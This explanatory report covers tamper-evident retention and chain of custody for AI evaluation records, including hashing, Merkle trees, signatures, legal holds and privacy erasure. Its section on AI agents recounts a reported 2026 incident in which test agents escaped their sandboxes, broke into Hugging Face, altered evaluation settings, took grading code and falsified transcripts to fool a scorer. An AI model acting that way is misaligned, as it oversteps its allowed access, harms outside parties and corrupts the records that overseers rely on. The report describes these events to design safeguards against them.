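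A digest takes up almost no space, but it is useful only alongside a copy of the file. If an auditor receives a set of weights in 2034, a matching digest shows that they are the weights from run 417. If the developer has deleted every copy, nobody can recover the weights from the digest or rerun the test. Training the model again is unlikely to help, because small differences in the order of calculations usually produce slightly different weights, and so a different digest.

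The developer should therefore keep the full weights of every version that it released or that supports a published claim. For other checkpoints, a digest and the training settings are a reasonable minimum. If two versions differ only by a small set of added weights, as with some kinds of fine-tuning, the developer can keep one full copy and the added weights. A copy compressed to lower precision is better than nothing, but it is a different system version and may answer some requests differently.

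A rerun also needs the serving software, system prompt and filters, which take up far less space than the weights.

Compliance mode suits weights less well than logs. A developer may later decide that a model is too dangerous to keep, or that the risk of theft outweighs the value of a rerun. Governance mode would allow deletion, ideally with the approval of two people from different teams and a permanent note of the reason. The digest and the test logs would remain locked.

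### What storage costs

Suppose a developer keeps the logs of 10,000 runs, at 200 megabytes each, for ten years. That comes to 2,000 gigabytes for 120 months, or 240,000 gigabyte-months. Each cent charged per gigabyte per month adds $2,400 to the total storage cost.

The table is based on a price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month, a typical US list price for standard cloud storage in recent years. It leaves out taxes and charges for requests and retrieval.

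| What the developer keeps for ten years | Size | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of 10,000 runs, one copy | 2 TB | $5,520 |
| The same logs, two copies | 4 TB | $11,040 |
| Weights of 20 released or tested versions | 40 TB | $110,400 |
| Weights of 500 checkpoints | 1,000 TB | $2,760,000 |

One copy of the logs costs about 55 cents per run. Logs that people rarely open can go into a storage class that costs up to 40% less, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 removes 30-day minimum for transitions to S3 Standard-IA* (2026). At the full discount, the total for one copy falls to $3,312.

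Cost is therefore a weak reason to delete evaluation logs. It is a stronger reason to delete checkpoints, since keeping all 500 costs 25 times as much as keeping the 20 most important. When brokers complained about the cost of WORM, they mostly meant the cost of building and running a second system. An AI developer can avoid much of that cost by having its test program write directly to locked storage.

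### The right to erasure

Companies also have reasons to delete data. A law firm writing about the J.P. Morgan case on JD Supra notes that many now try to keep only the data they need, to protect privacy and limit the damage from a cyberattack. In Europe, the law may require them to delete data.

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain cases, such as when an organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose. Evaluation records can easily contain personal data, because test prompts may come from real users' conversations, model replies may discuss real people, and logs may include graders' names.

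The right has exceptions for data that an organisation must keep under EU or member-state law, and for data it needs for legal claims. Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems begin, a provider could rely on the first exception to keep test reports that the Act requires. A developer that chose to lock its logs for ten years could not, because its own policy is not a legal obligation. An American record-keeping rule would not qualify either, because it isn't EU or member-state law. If a user made a valid erasure request, a developer with a compliance-mode lock could erase the data only by deleting its whole storage account.

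The best solution is to keep personal data out of the test. The developer can replace names and other identifying details in the prompts before the run starts. Replacing them afterwards would make the log differ from what the model received.

If the test needs real personal data, the developer can encrypt each person's data with a separate key before locking it, and store the keys somewhere that allows deletion. When someone makes a valid deletion request, the developer destroys that person's key and every backup of it. The locked file doesn't change, so its digest still matches, but nobody can read that person's data in it.

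European regulators have been cautious about whether this counts as erasure. In 2018, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, issued guidance on blockchains, which are also hard to erase. It accepted that such methods can make data practically inaccessible and so come closer to the effects of erasure, but it did not equate them with erasure. In April 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, published draft guidelines advising against storing personal data on a blockchain where doing so conflicts with data protection principles. The Board regards encrypted personal data as still personal.

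Both texts concern blockchains. A developer that uses a retention lock may have a weaker case, because it chose the lock and its length, while nobody can easily redesign an existing public blockchain. Someone who had copied the key before it was deleted, or who later broke the encryption, could also read the data. It is therefore best to rely on deleting keys only for data that the developer can't remove before locking the records, and to make the lock no longer than the developer can justify.

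Key deletion also lets a dishonest developer get around the lock. The developer could destroy the keys to 30 harmful replies and claim that privacy requests required it, leaving an auditor only the other 970 replies to check. The developer should therefore keep a locked entry for each deletion, with the date, the run and item numbers, the legal ground and the approver, but not the name of the person whose data was deleted. Any published result should state how many items an auditor can no longer read.

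## Detecting altered records with hashes, signatures and public logs

A retention lock stops staff from changing a record, but an outsider often has to trust the developer's claim that the lock was on. Hashes and signatures let outsiders check a record for changes themselves.

### Digests, signatures and timestamps

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, computes a 32-byte digest from a file of any size. Nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same digest, so if a log's digest matches one computed earlier, the log hasn't changed. The digest doesn't show who computed it or when, so an engineer who edits the log can replace the digest too.

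A digital signature links a record to its signer, who computes it from the record's digest with a private key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key. If R. Osei, who ran the invented developer's run 417, signs the log, a colleague who edits it later can't produce a valid signature for the new version without Osei's key. But Osei, or anyone who steals the key, could sign an edited log and put any date on it. Signatures can therefore help the developer detect tampering by a rogue employee, but outsiders can't rely on them to detect tampering by the developer if it controls all the keys.

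Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, looked for a way to prove a digital document's date. They started from the inventor's laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make tampering visible. An inventor could deposit a digital document with a time-stamping service, but the service could then read it and would have to store it. They proposed sending the service only the document's digest. The service adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it, and doesn't need to keep anything.

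Run 417 ended at 12:14 on 9 March 2026. A timestamp from 12:15 proves that the log existed in its present form by then, but not when the run took place, since the developer could have written the log earlier. A dishonest timestamping service could also sign a false date. The developer could also timestamp the logs of three runs, with 46, 31 and 20 compliant replies, and show an auditor only the log with 20.

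### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Haber and Stornetta linked the service's certificates in a hash chain to constrain a dishonest service. Each certificate includes information from the previous one, so inserting a backdated record would require the service to change certificates that other clients already held. An auditor who suspects tampering can ask those clients for their copies.

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, combines digests in pairs until only one, the root, remains. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) compares this to a tournament, with the root as the winner. Only the root has to be published, and the holder of a record can prove it was included by keeping a short list of the digests combined with it at each step.

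Suppose the developer has records of four runs. Run 414 had 46 compliant replies, run 415 had 31, run 416 crashed, and run 417 ended with 21, later corrected to 20. Somebody then changes the 31 in record 415 to 19, which puts the run below the developer's 2.5% limit. The table shows the effect on a chain and a tree, using invented digests shortened to four characters.

| Value | Computed from | Before the edit | After the edit |
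|---|---|---|---|
| Digest 414 | Record 414 | 3b9e | Unchanged |
| Digest 415 | Record 415 | 70c4 | e21d |
| Digest 416 | Record 416 | a85f | Unchanged |
| Digest 417 | Record 417 | 19d2 | Unchanged |
| Chain value 1 | A row of zeros and digest 414 | 62b0 | Unchanged |
| Chain value 2 | Chain value 1 and digest 415 | 5fa7 | c390 |
| Chain value 3 | Chain value 2 and digest 416 | 0d6b | 84fe |
| Chain value 4 | Chain value 3 and digest 417 | b712 | 2ea9 |
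| Left pair | Digests 414 and 415 | f40a | 9d35 |
| Right pair | Digests 416 and 417 | 48e6 | Unchanged |
| Root | Left pair and right pair | d1c8 | 776f |

The last chain value and the root each depend on every record, so an auditor who saved either one before the edit will see a mismatch.

The developer can also prove that the log contains record 417 without handing over the other records. It gives the auditor record 417, digest 416 and the digest of the left pair. The auditor computes digest 417, combines it with digest 416 to get the digest of the right pair, combines that with the digest of the left pair, and compares the result with the root. This inclusion proof takes two digests for four records, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of 2²⁰ records (about a million) needs 20 digests, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

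Proofs from a chain are much longer than proofs from a tree because the auditor may have to follow every link between the record and a trusted value. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) compares the two for a log of 80 million events. Proving that the log contained a randomly chosen event might take 800 megabytes with a chain, but took 3 kilobytes with their tree. Their prototype added 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or 10,500 if the signing took place elsewhere. Run 417 produced a reply about every eight seconds, so speed is no obstacle for most evaluation logs.

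### Why somebody else must hold the latest value

If only the developer holds the chain, it can edit record 415, recompute every later chain value in a fraction of a second, and delete the old values. The new chain is as valid as the old one, and an auditor a year later has nothing to compare it with. The developer could also delete record 417 and the last chain value, leaving a valid chain of three records. Haber and Stornetta recognised that somebody could still fake a chain longer than even the most suspicious challenger would check.

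The remedy is to give the latest chain value or root to outsiders, who act as witnesses. *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020) reports that the company Surety has run a hash chain since 1995. Surety prints the current value in the *New York Times*, so a forger would have to alter newspapers in libraries and private homes. An AI developer could simply email its root to an auditor and a regulator after each run. Each would need to store only 32 bytes per run and would learn nothing about the results. The root doesn't protect against changes made before it is sent, so a developer that sends it weekly would have up to a week to alter records undetected.

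A developer that chooses its own witnesses might choose people who would help it cheat. Haber and Stornetta also proposed a scheme in which the record's digest determines which members of a large group must sign it as witnesses. If a fraction ε of the group is dishonest and the scheme picks k members, a forger has to try about ε⁻ᵏ versions of the record to get only dishonest witnesses. If one member in ten is dishonest and the scheme picks ten witnesses, that is about 10 billion attempts. If 90% were dishonest, the scheme would need 219 witnesses to give the same protection.

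*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) addresses a different threat, in which an attacker takes over the machine that writes the log. The logging machine protects each entry with a secret key, hashes that key to get the next one, and erases the old key. An attacker who breaks in after entry 300 finds only the key for entry 301 and can't work backwards to forge earlier entries. The scheme doesn't protect entries written after the break-in. A trusted machine elsewhere holds the first key and can use it to check the whole log.

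This would suit tests of AI agents that might escape their test environment. If an agent took over the logging machine halfway through a run, it couldn't alter the records of its earlier actions undetected. But the auditor, not the developer, should hold the first key, since anyone with that key can compute all the later ones and forge the whole log. Schneier and Kelsey also suggested that machines record each other's latest chain values in their own logs. If two competing AI developers did the same, each would have evidence that could expose changes to the other's earlier entries.

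Records that a developer keeps for ten years may outlast the cryptography that protects them. Bayer and colleagues showed how to renew a timestamp before its hash function or signature method becomes unsafe, by timestamping the record and its old timestamp together with a stronger method. This corrected a mistake in the 1991 paper, which described renewing only the old timestamp. With that approach, a forger could attach the renewed timestamp to a different record if somebody later found a way to make two files with the same digest.

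### Consistency proofs and split views

Certificate Transparency is a system for checking website certificates using public logs built on Merkle trees. Browsers rely on these certificates to confirm that they have reached, say, a bank's real website, so a criminal with a false certificate could impersonate the bank. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes a protocol in which the organisations that issue certificates add them to the logs. The bank can then watch the logs for certificates it never requested. For each certificate it accepts, the log operator returns a signed timestamp, which is evidence against the operator if the certificate never appears in the log.

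Anyone who holds an old root can ask for a consistency proof, which shows that the operator has only added entries since then. Suppose an auditor has the root of a tree of four run records, and the developer adds three more. The developer supplies a single digest covering the three new records, and the auditor hashes that digest together with the old root and checks that the result matches the new root. If somebody had edited record 415 in the meantime, the values wouldn't match. Other log sizes need a few more digests, but a log of a million entries never needs more than 21.

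An operator can still cheat by keeping two logs. The hypothetical developer could show a regulator a log that includes run 415 and an auditor one that omits it. Entries would only be added to each log, never changed or removed, so both outsiders would receive valid proofs indefinitely. They could discover the deception only by comparing roots. Two different roots for the same number of entries would prove it, because the developer signed both. If the logs had different lengths, the outsiders could ask the developer for a consistency proof between the two roots, which it couldn't produce.

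Laurie and colleagues leave such comparisons outside their protocol, so they say users must treat each log as a trusted third party. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors pass roots to one another or that the operator publish them where everyone sees the same value. They also assume at least one auditor is incorruptible, because tampering goes undetected unless someone examines the log.

Browsers can reject certificates that aren't in a Certificate Transparency log, which gives issuers a strong reason to log them. AI developers lack a similar incentive to log evaluation runs publicly, since few customers would reject a model over missing log entries. A regulator or a large customer could create one by accepting only results from runs that the developer logged before starting them.

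### Signed models and software

AI companies now use some of these methods for models. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for model signatures. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. A program lists the digest of every file in the model, including its weights and configuration, and signs the list. Users recompute the digests and check the signature. The signature is in a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model.

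Developers can sign with their own keys or use Sigstore, an open-source signing system. Sigstore checks the signer's identity through an existing login and issues a short-lived certificate, which leaves a thief little time to misuse a stolen key. It also records signatures in a public log, where developers can look for signatures in their name that they didn't make.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF has also worked with Google to add model signing to Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models and datasets. These signatures help only if users check them before loading a model.

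The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signing a model at the end of training as well as at publication, because an insider could alter it in between. The same method can tie a test score to a model's digest, in the form "model X has property P, as attested by identity A". A developer that signed its 2.0% result couldn't later deny having made the claim or reuse it for another model. The score could still be false, in which case the Coalition's remedy is for users to stop trusting the signer.

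Software companies also sign attestations of how they built a program, with digests of the source code and the finished file. An AI developer can do this for its test program, so an auditor can trace the grader to an exact version of its code. The auditor can also rebuild the program and check that the digests match. Liu and Tsai (2026) note in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, pass this check.

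Many people run compressed copies of AI models, often made by a third party, and the original developer's signature doesn't cover them. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most popular collections of compressed models on Hugging Face. None recorded enough about how its files were made for an outsider to recreate them exactly. For four collections, the researchers worked out the missing compiler setting and compression recipe, and could then recreate exactly seven of eight files on one type of processor and five of eight on another.

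A different compiler setting can change a compressed model file, so a hash mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that someone tampered with it. Statistical checks could distinguish these harmless changes from tampering spread evenly across the model if the tampering affected more than about 0.2% of the weights, but they missed a targeted edit. An evaluation record therefore needs the hash of the exact file tested as well as the hash of the original weights.

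Developers can also link a model's successive versions in a hash chain. The audit-trail software by Ojewale and colleagues does this for events such as training runs and deployments, but a developer that keeps the chain to itself can still rebuild it with altered records. Liu and Tsai describe a draft internet standard that records the digests of the original weights, the compressed file and the compression tool. It doesn't record how the tool was built, so an outsider may be unable to repeat the compression.

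### What hashing costs

Hashing a 200-megabyte evaluation log takes about a second on an ordinary computer, but model weights take longer. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) found that GPT2-XL, a model with about 1.6 billion parameters, took 34 seconds to save and up to 26 seconds to hash. Their software hashes on graphics processors, where AI models usually run, and was up to 269 times faster than the ordinary method.

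*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that hashing a 100-gigabyte model on an ordinary processor can take several minutes. At that rate, a two-terabyte model would take an hour or more. That delay is acceptable once per evaluation run but not each time a server loads the model. If fine-tuning changes only some of the layers, a Merkle tree reduces the work because the hashing program can reuse the digests of the unchanged layers.

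### Commitments and salts

To fix a record's contents now but keep them secret until later, a developer can publish a digest of the record, called a commitment, and reveal the record itself when it is ready. For example, a developer might keep its 1,000 test questions private so that they don't end up in anyone's training data. If it publishes the root of a Merkle tree of the questions in March 2026 and reveals the questions in 2028, anyone can check that they are the same ones. The developer could also reveal only 50 of them, each with an inclusion proof of about ten digests. The commitment doesn't show that the questions stayed secret in the meantime, or that the developer didn't train on them.

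An outside laboratory can protect its independence with a commitment. If it publishes a digest of its findings before showing them to the developer, it can later prove whether the published findings match the originals.

A plain digest doesn't hide data that people can guess. The result of the refusal test must be a whole number from 0 to 1,000, so a competitor could hash all 1,001 possibilities in less than a second and see which one matches. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random value, called a salt, to the result before hashing it. With a 32-byte salt, the competitor would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ values for each possible result. The developer keeps the salt secret until it reveals the salt and the result together.

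Each entry in a tree of verdicts needs its own salt. An inclusion proof for item 637 may contain the digest of item 638, whose verdict can only be "complied" or "refused". Without a salt, the auditor could learn the verdict by hashing both possibilities and comparing the results with the digest.

A dishonest developer could publish one commitment to a good result and another to a bad one, then open whichever suited it. Each commitment should therefore include a run number from the register, and the developer should promise in advance to open all of them by a fixed date. If it refuses to open one, readers can tell that it is withholding a result, even though they can't see what the result was.

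### Public logs and blockchains

Blockchains grew out of this work, and the paper that introduced Bitcoin cites both of the time-stamping papers from the early 1990s. Like Surety's service, Bitcoin links its entries in a hash chain, but thousands of independent computers hold copies of the chain and follow common rules for deciding which entry comes next, so users don't have to trust a single operator.

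A blockchain makes it much harder to show different histories to different people, so it could be useful when the parties can't agree on a trusted operator, such as when AI developers and regulators in rival countries want to share a log. But users pay fees and wait longer for confirmation. They also can't delete entries, so they should never put personal data there, or digests of data that someone could guess.

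A public log runs on ordinary servers and can accept entries quickly and cheaply, but it needs witnesses who keep and compare its roots. A log with several independent witnesses is probably enough for most AI developers. A developer that wants more assurance can put one root a day on an existing blockchain, paying a single fee per root no matter how many records it covers. A "private blockchain" on computers the developer controls gives outsiders no more protection than a hash chain the developer keeps to itself.

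### False and missing entries

Newspapers, public logs and blockchains preserve false entries just as they preserve true ones. If a grader mistakes 30 harmful replies for refusals, the developer can produce a valid inclusion proof for each of the 30 wrong verdicts. Similarly, Laurie and colleagues say their logs of website certificates don't prevent anyone from issuing a false certificate, and only help the people affected notice it.

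Missing entries are harder to notice. A run that the developer never logged has no digest, so its absence will not cause any proof to fail. An auditor can also overlook runs that are in the log, because a valid inclusion proof for run 417 gives no information about the results of runs 414 to 416. The auditor should therefore ask for the complete list of entries, recompute the root from it, and compare the run numbers with the register.

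## Keeping custody from creation to hand-over

A digest can show an auditor that a log has changed, but not who had the log at the time. A chain of custody records who had it. Police keep one for objects such as bags of drugs, which look alike and pass through many hands. Digital files need one too, because people can copy them perfectly and edit them without leaving a visible mark.

### What courts ask for

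US federal courts treat chain of custody as one way to authenticate evidence. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, whoever offers an item must produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is what they say it is. This is a low standard, because the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the item genuine. The jury decides how far to trust it.

A developer could authenticate an evaluation log by calling the engineer who wrote the test program as a witness. Since December 2017, the developer has been able to submit a written certificate from a qualified person instead. Under Rule 902(13), that person certifies that the system that generated the record produces accurate results. Under Rule 902(14), the person certifies a copy of a file, usually by stating that its digest matches the original's. The developer must give the other side notice and a chance to inspect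 the record. The certificate settles only authenticity, so an opponent could accept that the grader produced these 1,000 verdicts and still argue that the grader was too lenient.

ISO/IEC 27037, a 2012 international guideline on collecting and preserving digital evidence, calls for a custody record that gives each item a unique identifier and shows who accessed it, when and where, who took it out of storage, and why. If someone could not avoid changing the item, the record should name that person and give the justification. The guideline is mainly for investigators who arrive after an event, but an AI developer can start the same record when a run begins.

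In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the US Supreme Court noted that gaps in custody normally weaken evidence rather than exclude it, and that prosecutors need not call everyone who handled an item. Judges are stricter when nothing connects an item to its claimed source. In *Lorraine v. Markel American Insurance* (2007), both sides attached emails to their motions without authenticating them, so Magistrate Judge Paul Grimm dismissed both motions and let the parties file again with proper evidence.

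| Gap in the history of run 417's log | Probable effect in a US federal court |
|---|---|
| Nobody can say which program produced the file | The judge may exclude it |
| The developer destroyed the log in bad faith and offers a spreadsheet of the scores instead | The judge may exclude the spreadsheet as proof of what the log contained |
| The log sat on a shared server for four days before anyone computed a digest | The jury may see it, but the opponent can suggest that someone edited it |
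| Nobody recorded who held the drive over a weekend, but the digest matches one the auditor already had | Little effect |

If a weekend is missing from the custody record for a bag of drugs, nobody can fully remove the doubt. If the same gap appears in the record for a file, a digest that matches one taken before the weekend shows that the contents did not change, although somebody may have read or copied them. Nothing can make up for a gap in custody before the first digest is taken.

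### A custody procedure

The developer should first name a custodian whose pay and promotion don't depend on the test results, for example someone in the legal department. The company's internal auditors are better placed to check the custodian than to take the role themselves, which would require them to audit their own work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal audit as a function that reports directly to the board, which makes it harder for a manager to suppress its findings.

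Next, the developer separates the rights to write, approve and delete. The test program can only add files, and someone outside the test team approves each correction and export. Two people from different departments must approve deleting a record after its retention period. A company with five employees can't divide the work this way, but it could have an outside law firm give the second approval for deletions.

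The storage system should log every time someone reads or changes a record. Reads matter because an engineer who has seen private test questions might use them in training. Amazon's cloud service, for example, doesn't log reads of individual files unless the customer turns that feature on.

To hand over records, the custodian exports the files, a list of their digests, and the matching part of the run register so the recipient can check for missing runs. The custodian should send the list by a different route from the files, because someone who intercepted both could replace both. The recipient recomputes the digests before opening anything and signs a receipt. If a digest doesn't match, the recipient keeps the faulty copy and asks for another.

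The custody log for the invented developer's 2.0% claim might look like this, with digests shortened to four characters.

| No. | Time (UTC) | Who | What they did and why | Digest check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 March 2026, 12:15 | Test program | Closed the record of run 417 and moved it to locked storage | Record 417: 19d2 |
| 2 | 10 March, 09:40 | M. Ito; L. Brandt approved | Added correction 1 as a separate file | Correction: 5c08; record still 19d2 |
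| 3 | 4 May, 13:20 | S. Varga, communications | Read the record to check a draft announcement | Record still 19d2 |
| 4 | 1 September, 09:05 | N. Farah, custodian | Placed a legal hold after a customer threatened to sue | Both match |
| 5 | 14 September, 10:30 | N. Farah; L. Brandt approved | Copied both files to encrypted drive 7 for the outside auditor | Not computed |
| 6 | 14 September, 15:10 | N. Farah to J. Lindqvist, auditor | Handed over drive 7 in person; sent the password and digests separately | Not computed |
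| 7 | 14 September, 16:00 | J. Lindqvist | Checked drive 7 before opening the files | Correction matches; record gives e6f1 |
| 8 | 15 September, 09:15 | N. Farah to J. Lindqvist | Found that the first copy had stopped early; handed over a new copy on drive 8 | Record on drive 8: 19d2 |
| 9 | 15 September, 10:00 | J. Lindqvist | Checked drive 8, signed a receipt and kept drive 7 | Record matches |

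Farah skipped the digest check in entry 5, and the mistake was not discovered until Lindqvist made the check in entry 7. The log should keep both entries. If Farah had deleted them, Lindqvist would hold a drive with a different version of the record and no explanation for it. The log needs the same protection as the records, since Farah could otherwise rewrite it.

### Records too sensitive to copy

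Some records, such as AI replies that explain how to make a nerve agent, are too dangerous or valuable for a developer to give away. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports on a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence think tank, that studied how to give outside evaluators safe access to AI systems. Google funded the work, which drew on 39 experts. For evaluation data and results, the report rates only accidental exposure as a high risk.

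The report's recommended controls include environments from which nobody can export data, logs of each session, credentials that expire automatically, and contracts requiring evaluators to destroy data. Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard and described access decisions as ad hoc. They did not cover regulators or law enforcement, which may have legal powers to demand copies.

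The simplest arrangement is for the auditor to read the records at the developer's office. In a California copyright case brought by authors, OpenAI agreed in 2024 to show its training data in a secured room, on a computer with no internet connection. The authors' representatives could take notes but not copy the data. An auditor in such a room should leave with the digest of every file read, to identify the same files later. The auditor should compute those digests with a program of their own choosing, because the developer controls the computer.

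Two of the taskforce's controls can hinder an audit. From a session log, the developer can see which runs the auditor searched for, and so which ones the auditor suspects. A neutral party could hold that log and check it only for signs of theft. A duty to destroy data can also leave the auditor unable to defend a finding that the developer later disputes.

Third-party escrow can solve the second problem. Software customers already use it by having a neutral company store a program's source code and release it if the supplier goes out of business. An escrow company could hold an encrypted copy of the evaluation records and release it under a court order, if the developer goes bankrupt, or in a dispute over the audit. The developer, the auditor and the escrow company could each hold one share of the key, with any two shares enough to open the files, so that the developer couldn't block access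 alone and the escrow company couldn't read the files alone. Someone should check the digests and open a few files on the day of deposit, in case the copy is faulty.

Developers can also give different people different levels of access. Gomez and colleagues argue that a chief audit executive inside the company, working with outside specialists, makes this easier. The executive could read the nerve-agent replies while the specialists see only the verdicts and settings. But outsiders must then trust an employee about the most important records.

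Special hardware can sometimes protect the secrets of both the developer and the evaluator during a test. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of a Google model inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer. Google didn't see the test questions, and the outside evaluator, AVERI, didn't see the model's weights. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the replies from its run.

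### The erased search results in The New York Times's case

When outsiders work on a developer's computers, their own notes and results are also in the developer's custody. The New York Times and other newspapers learned this while suing OpenAI for using their articles without permission. In autumn 2024, OpenAI gave them two virtual machines (simulated computers running on a larger one) so they could search its training data for their articles. The newspapers' lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since 1 November, according to Austin (2024).

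On 14 November, OpenAI engineers erased the newspapers' programs and search results from one of the machines. In a letter to Judge Ona Wang, quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*, the newspapers said they had no reason to believe the erasure was intentional. OpenAI recovered most of the data, but the newspapers said the folder structure and file names were permanently lost. They therefore couldn't use the recovered files to find where the articles had appeared in the training data, and had to redo a week's work.

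OpenAI gave the court a different account two days after the letter. It said that the newspapers had asked for a change to the machine's configuration, and that this change had removed the folder structure and some file names from a drive meant only for temporary storage. It saw no reason to think any files had been lost.

Both accounts are compatible with an honest mistake. A custody rule that nobody changes the machine until both sides have confirmed a backup would have been enough to prevent it. The newspapers could also have exported their results each evening, if OpenAI's security rules allowed it. The training data survived, so the newspapers lost time but no evidence. However, an auditor whose only notes were on a developer's machine might not be able to repeat the work.

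A separate dispute in the same case led Judge Wang to issue a much broader order in May 2025. It required OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise delete, including conversations users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments, but a district judge upheld the order. The duty to keep new logs ended that September.

### AI agents that can reach the records

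Custody procedures are usually designed as if only people would alter a record. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environments, communicated through an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says this was a by-product of the agents' attempts to solve their test tasks. On 19 July, five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

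A log that was accurate when written can become misleading if a setting changes later in the run. If the test program records the settings at 10:00 and an agent changes one at 11:00, the log will still show the old value. The developer should record the settings again at the end of the run, from a computer the agent can't access.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done. They worked for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, with Greenblatt on contract from Redwood Research. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, they found that about 1,200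 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

Agents had falsified some of these records. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, the agent appeared to run one command but had actually run another. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious experiments. The agents wanted to fool an automated scorer, not the people investigating them, and wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts. Keeping the authoritative log outside the agents' environments made a practical difference, because some agents considered editing the logs inside their environments but correctly concluded that these weren't the authoritative copies.

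The researchers also tested whether the records were complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of relevant activity on the board. Most transcripts had small pieces missing, often because an agent's environment had reset. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

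The researchers' first set of about 285 transcripts was less complete because OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the break-in. After the researchers pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a larger set based on a simpler search, and the researchers substantially revised their report. An auditor should ask how a developer selected the records it hands over.

One gap in custody remains, because OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the board in any important way, but they can't rule it out. If OpenAI had copied the board on 13 July, when the attack on Hugging Face ended, and kept that copy out of the agents' reach, the researchers could have compared the two copies.

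Staff trying to stop an incident can destroy evidence of it. When OpenAI rebuilt a compromised system in early July, it cleared an earlier message board as a side effect, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The managers in charge of the response didn't yet understand the board's significance, but the company had preserved the old system's storage before the rebuild.

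Later that month, OpenAI's staff preserved files that agents had left on an outside service before removing them from public view. The files contained Hugging Face passwords or similar credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these after its own break-in, which helped the companies realise that they were investigating the same incident. Incident plans should therefore require staff to copy a system before they wipe it, unless the delay would let the attack continue.

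The researchers couldn't read all the transcripts, since many ran to millions of tokens. They relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and say they can't rule out that it misled them. An AI agent that helps with an investigation should have read-only access to records, and the custody log should name the model it runs on.

### Legal holds after the 2026 lawsuits

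In the United States, a company's duty to preserve evidence begins when it should reasonably expect a lawsuit, which may be on the day of a serious incident. The company then issues a legal hold, which tells staff what to keep and stops automatic deletion.

Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a company loses electronic evidence because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and the evidence can't be replaced, the judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The judge can tell a jury to assume that the evidence was unfavourable to the company, or decide the case against the company, only if it meant to deprive the other side of the evidence. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

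AI companies now have several reasons to preserve records. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

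A hold that covers only the final test reports would be too narrow for these companies, because whether safeguards were adequate may depend on aborted runs, ignored alerts, approvals given in chat messages and the instructions given to agents. The custodian should also find out which systems delete data automatically, including rented computers that the provider wipes after each job. If agents can delete files, the hold has to remove that permission, because an agent won't necessarily follow an email about preservation.

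The model may be evidence. OpenAI moved the weights of the internal research model behind most of the attack, and those of other models in the same family, to restricted storage. It then removed the copies from their original locations. This reduces the danger while preserving the weights, provided the company doesn't lose the encryption keys. A custody log should record each such move, with the digest of the weights before and after.

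### Candid notes

Lawyers and managers sometimes object that permanent records make people less honest. An engineer who thinks "this safeguard is useless" may not write it down if the sentence could appear in court eight years later, and the company would then lose a warning it needed. The objection is plausible, and outside investigators can feel similar pressure. Wijk and colleagues say they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions.

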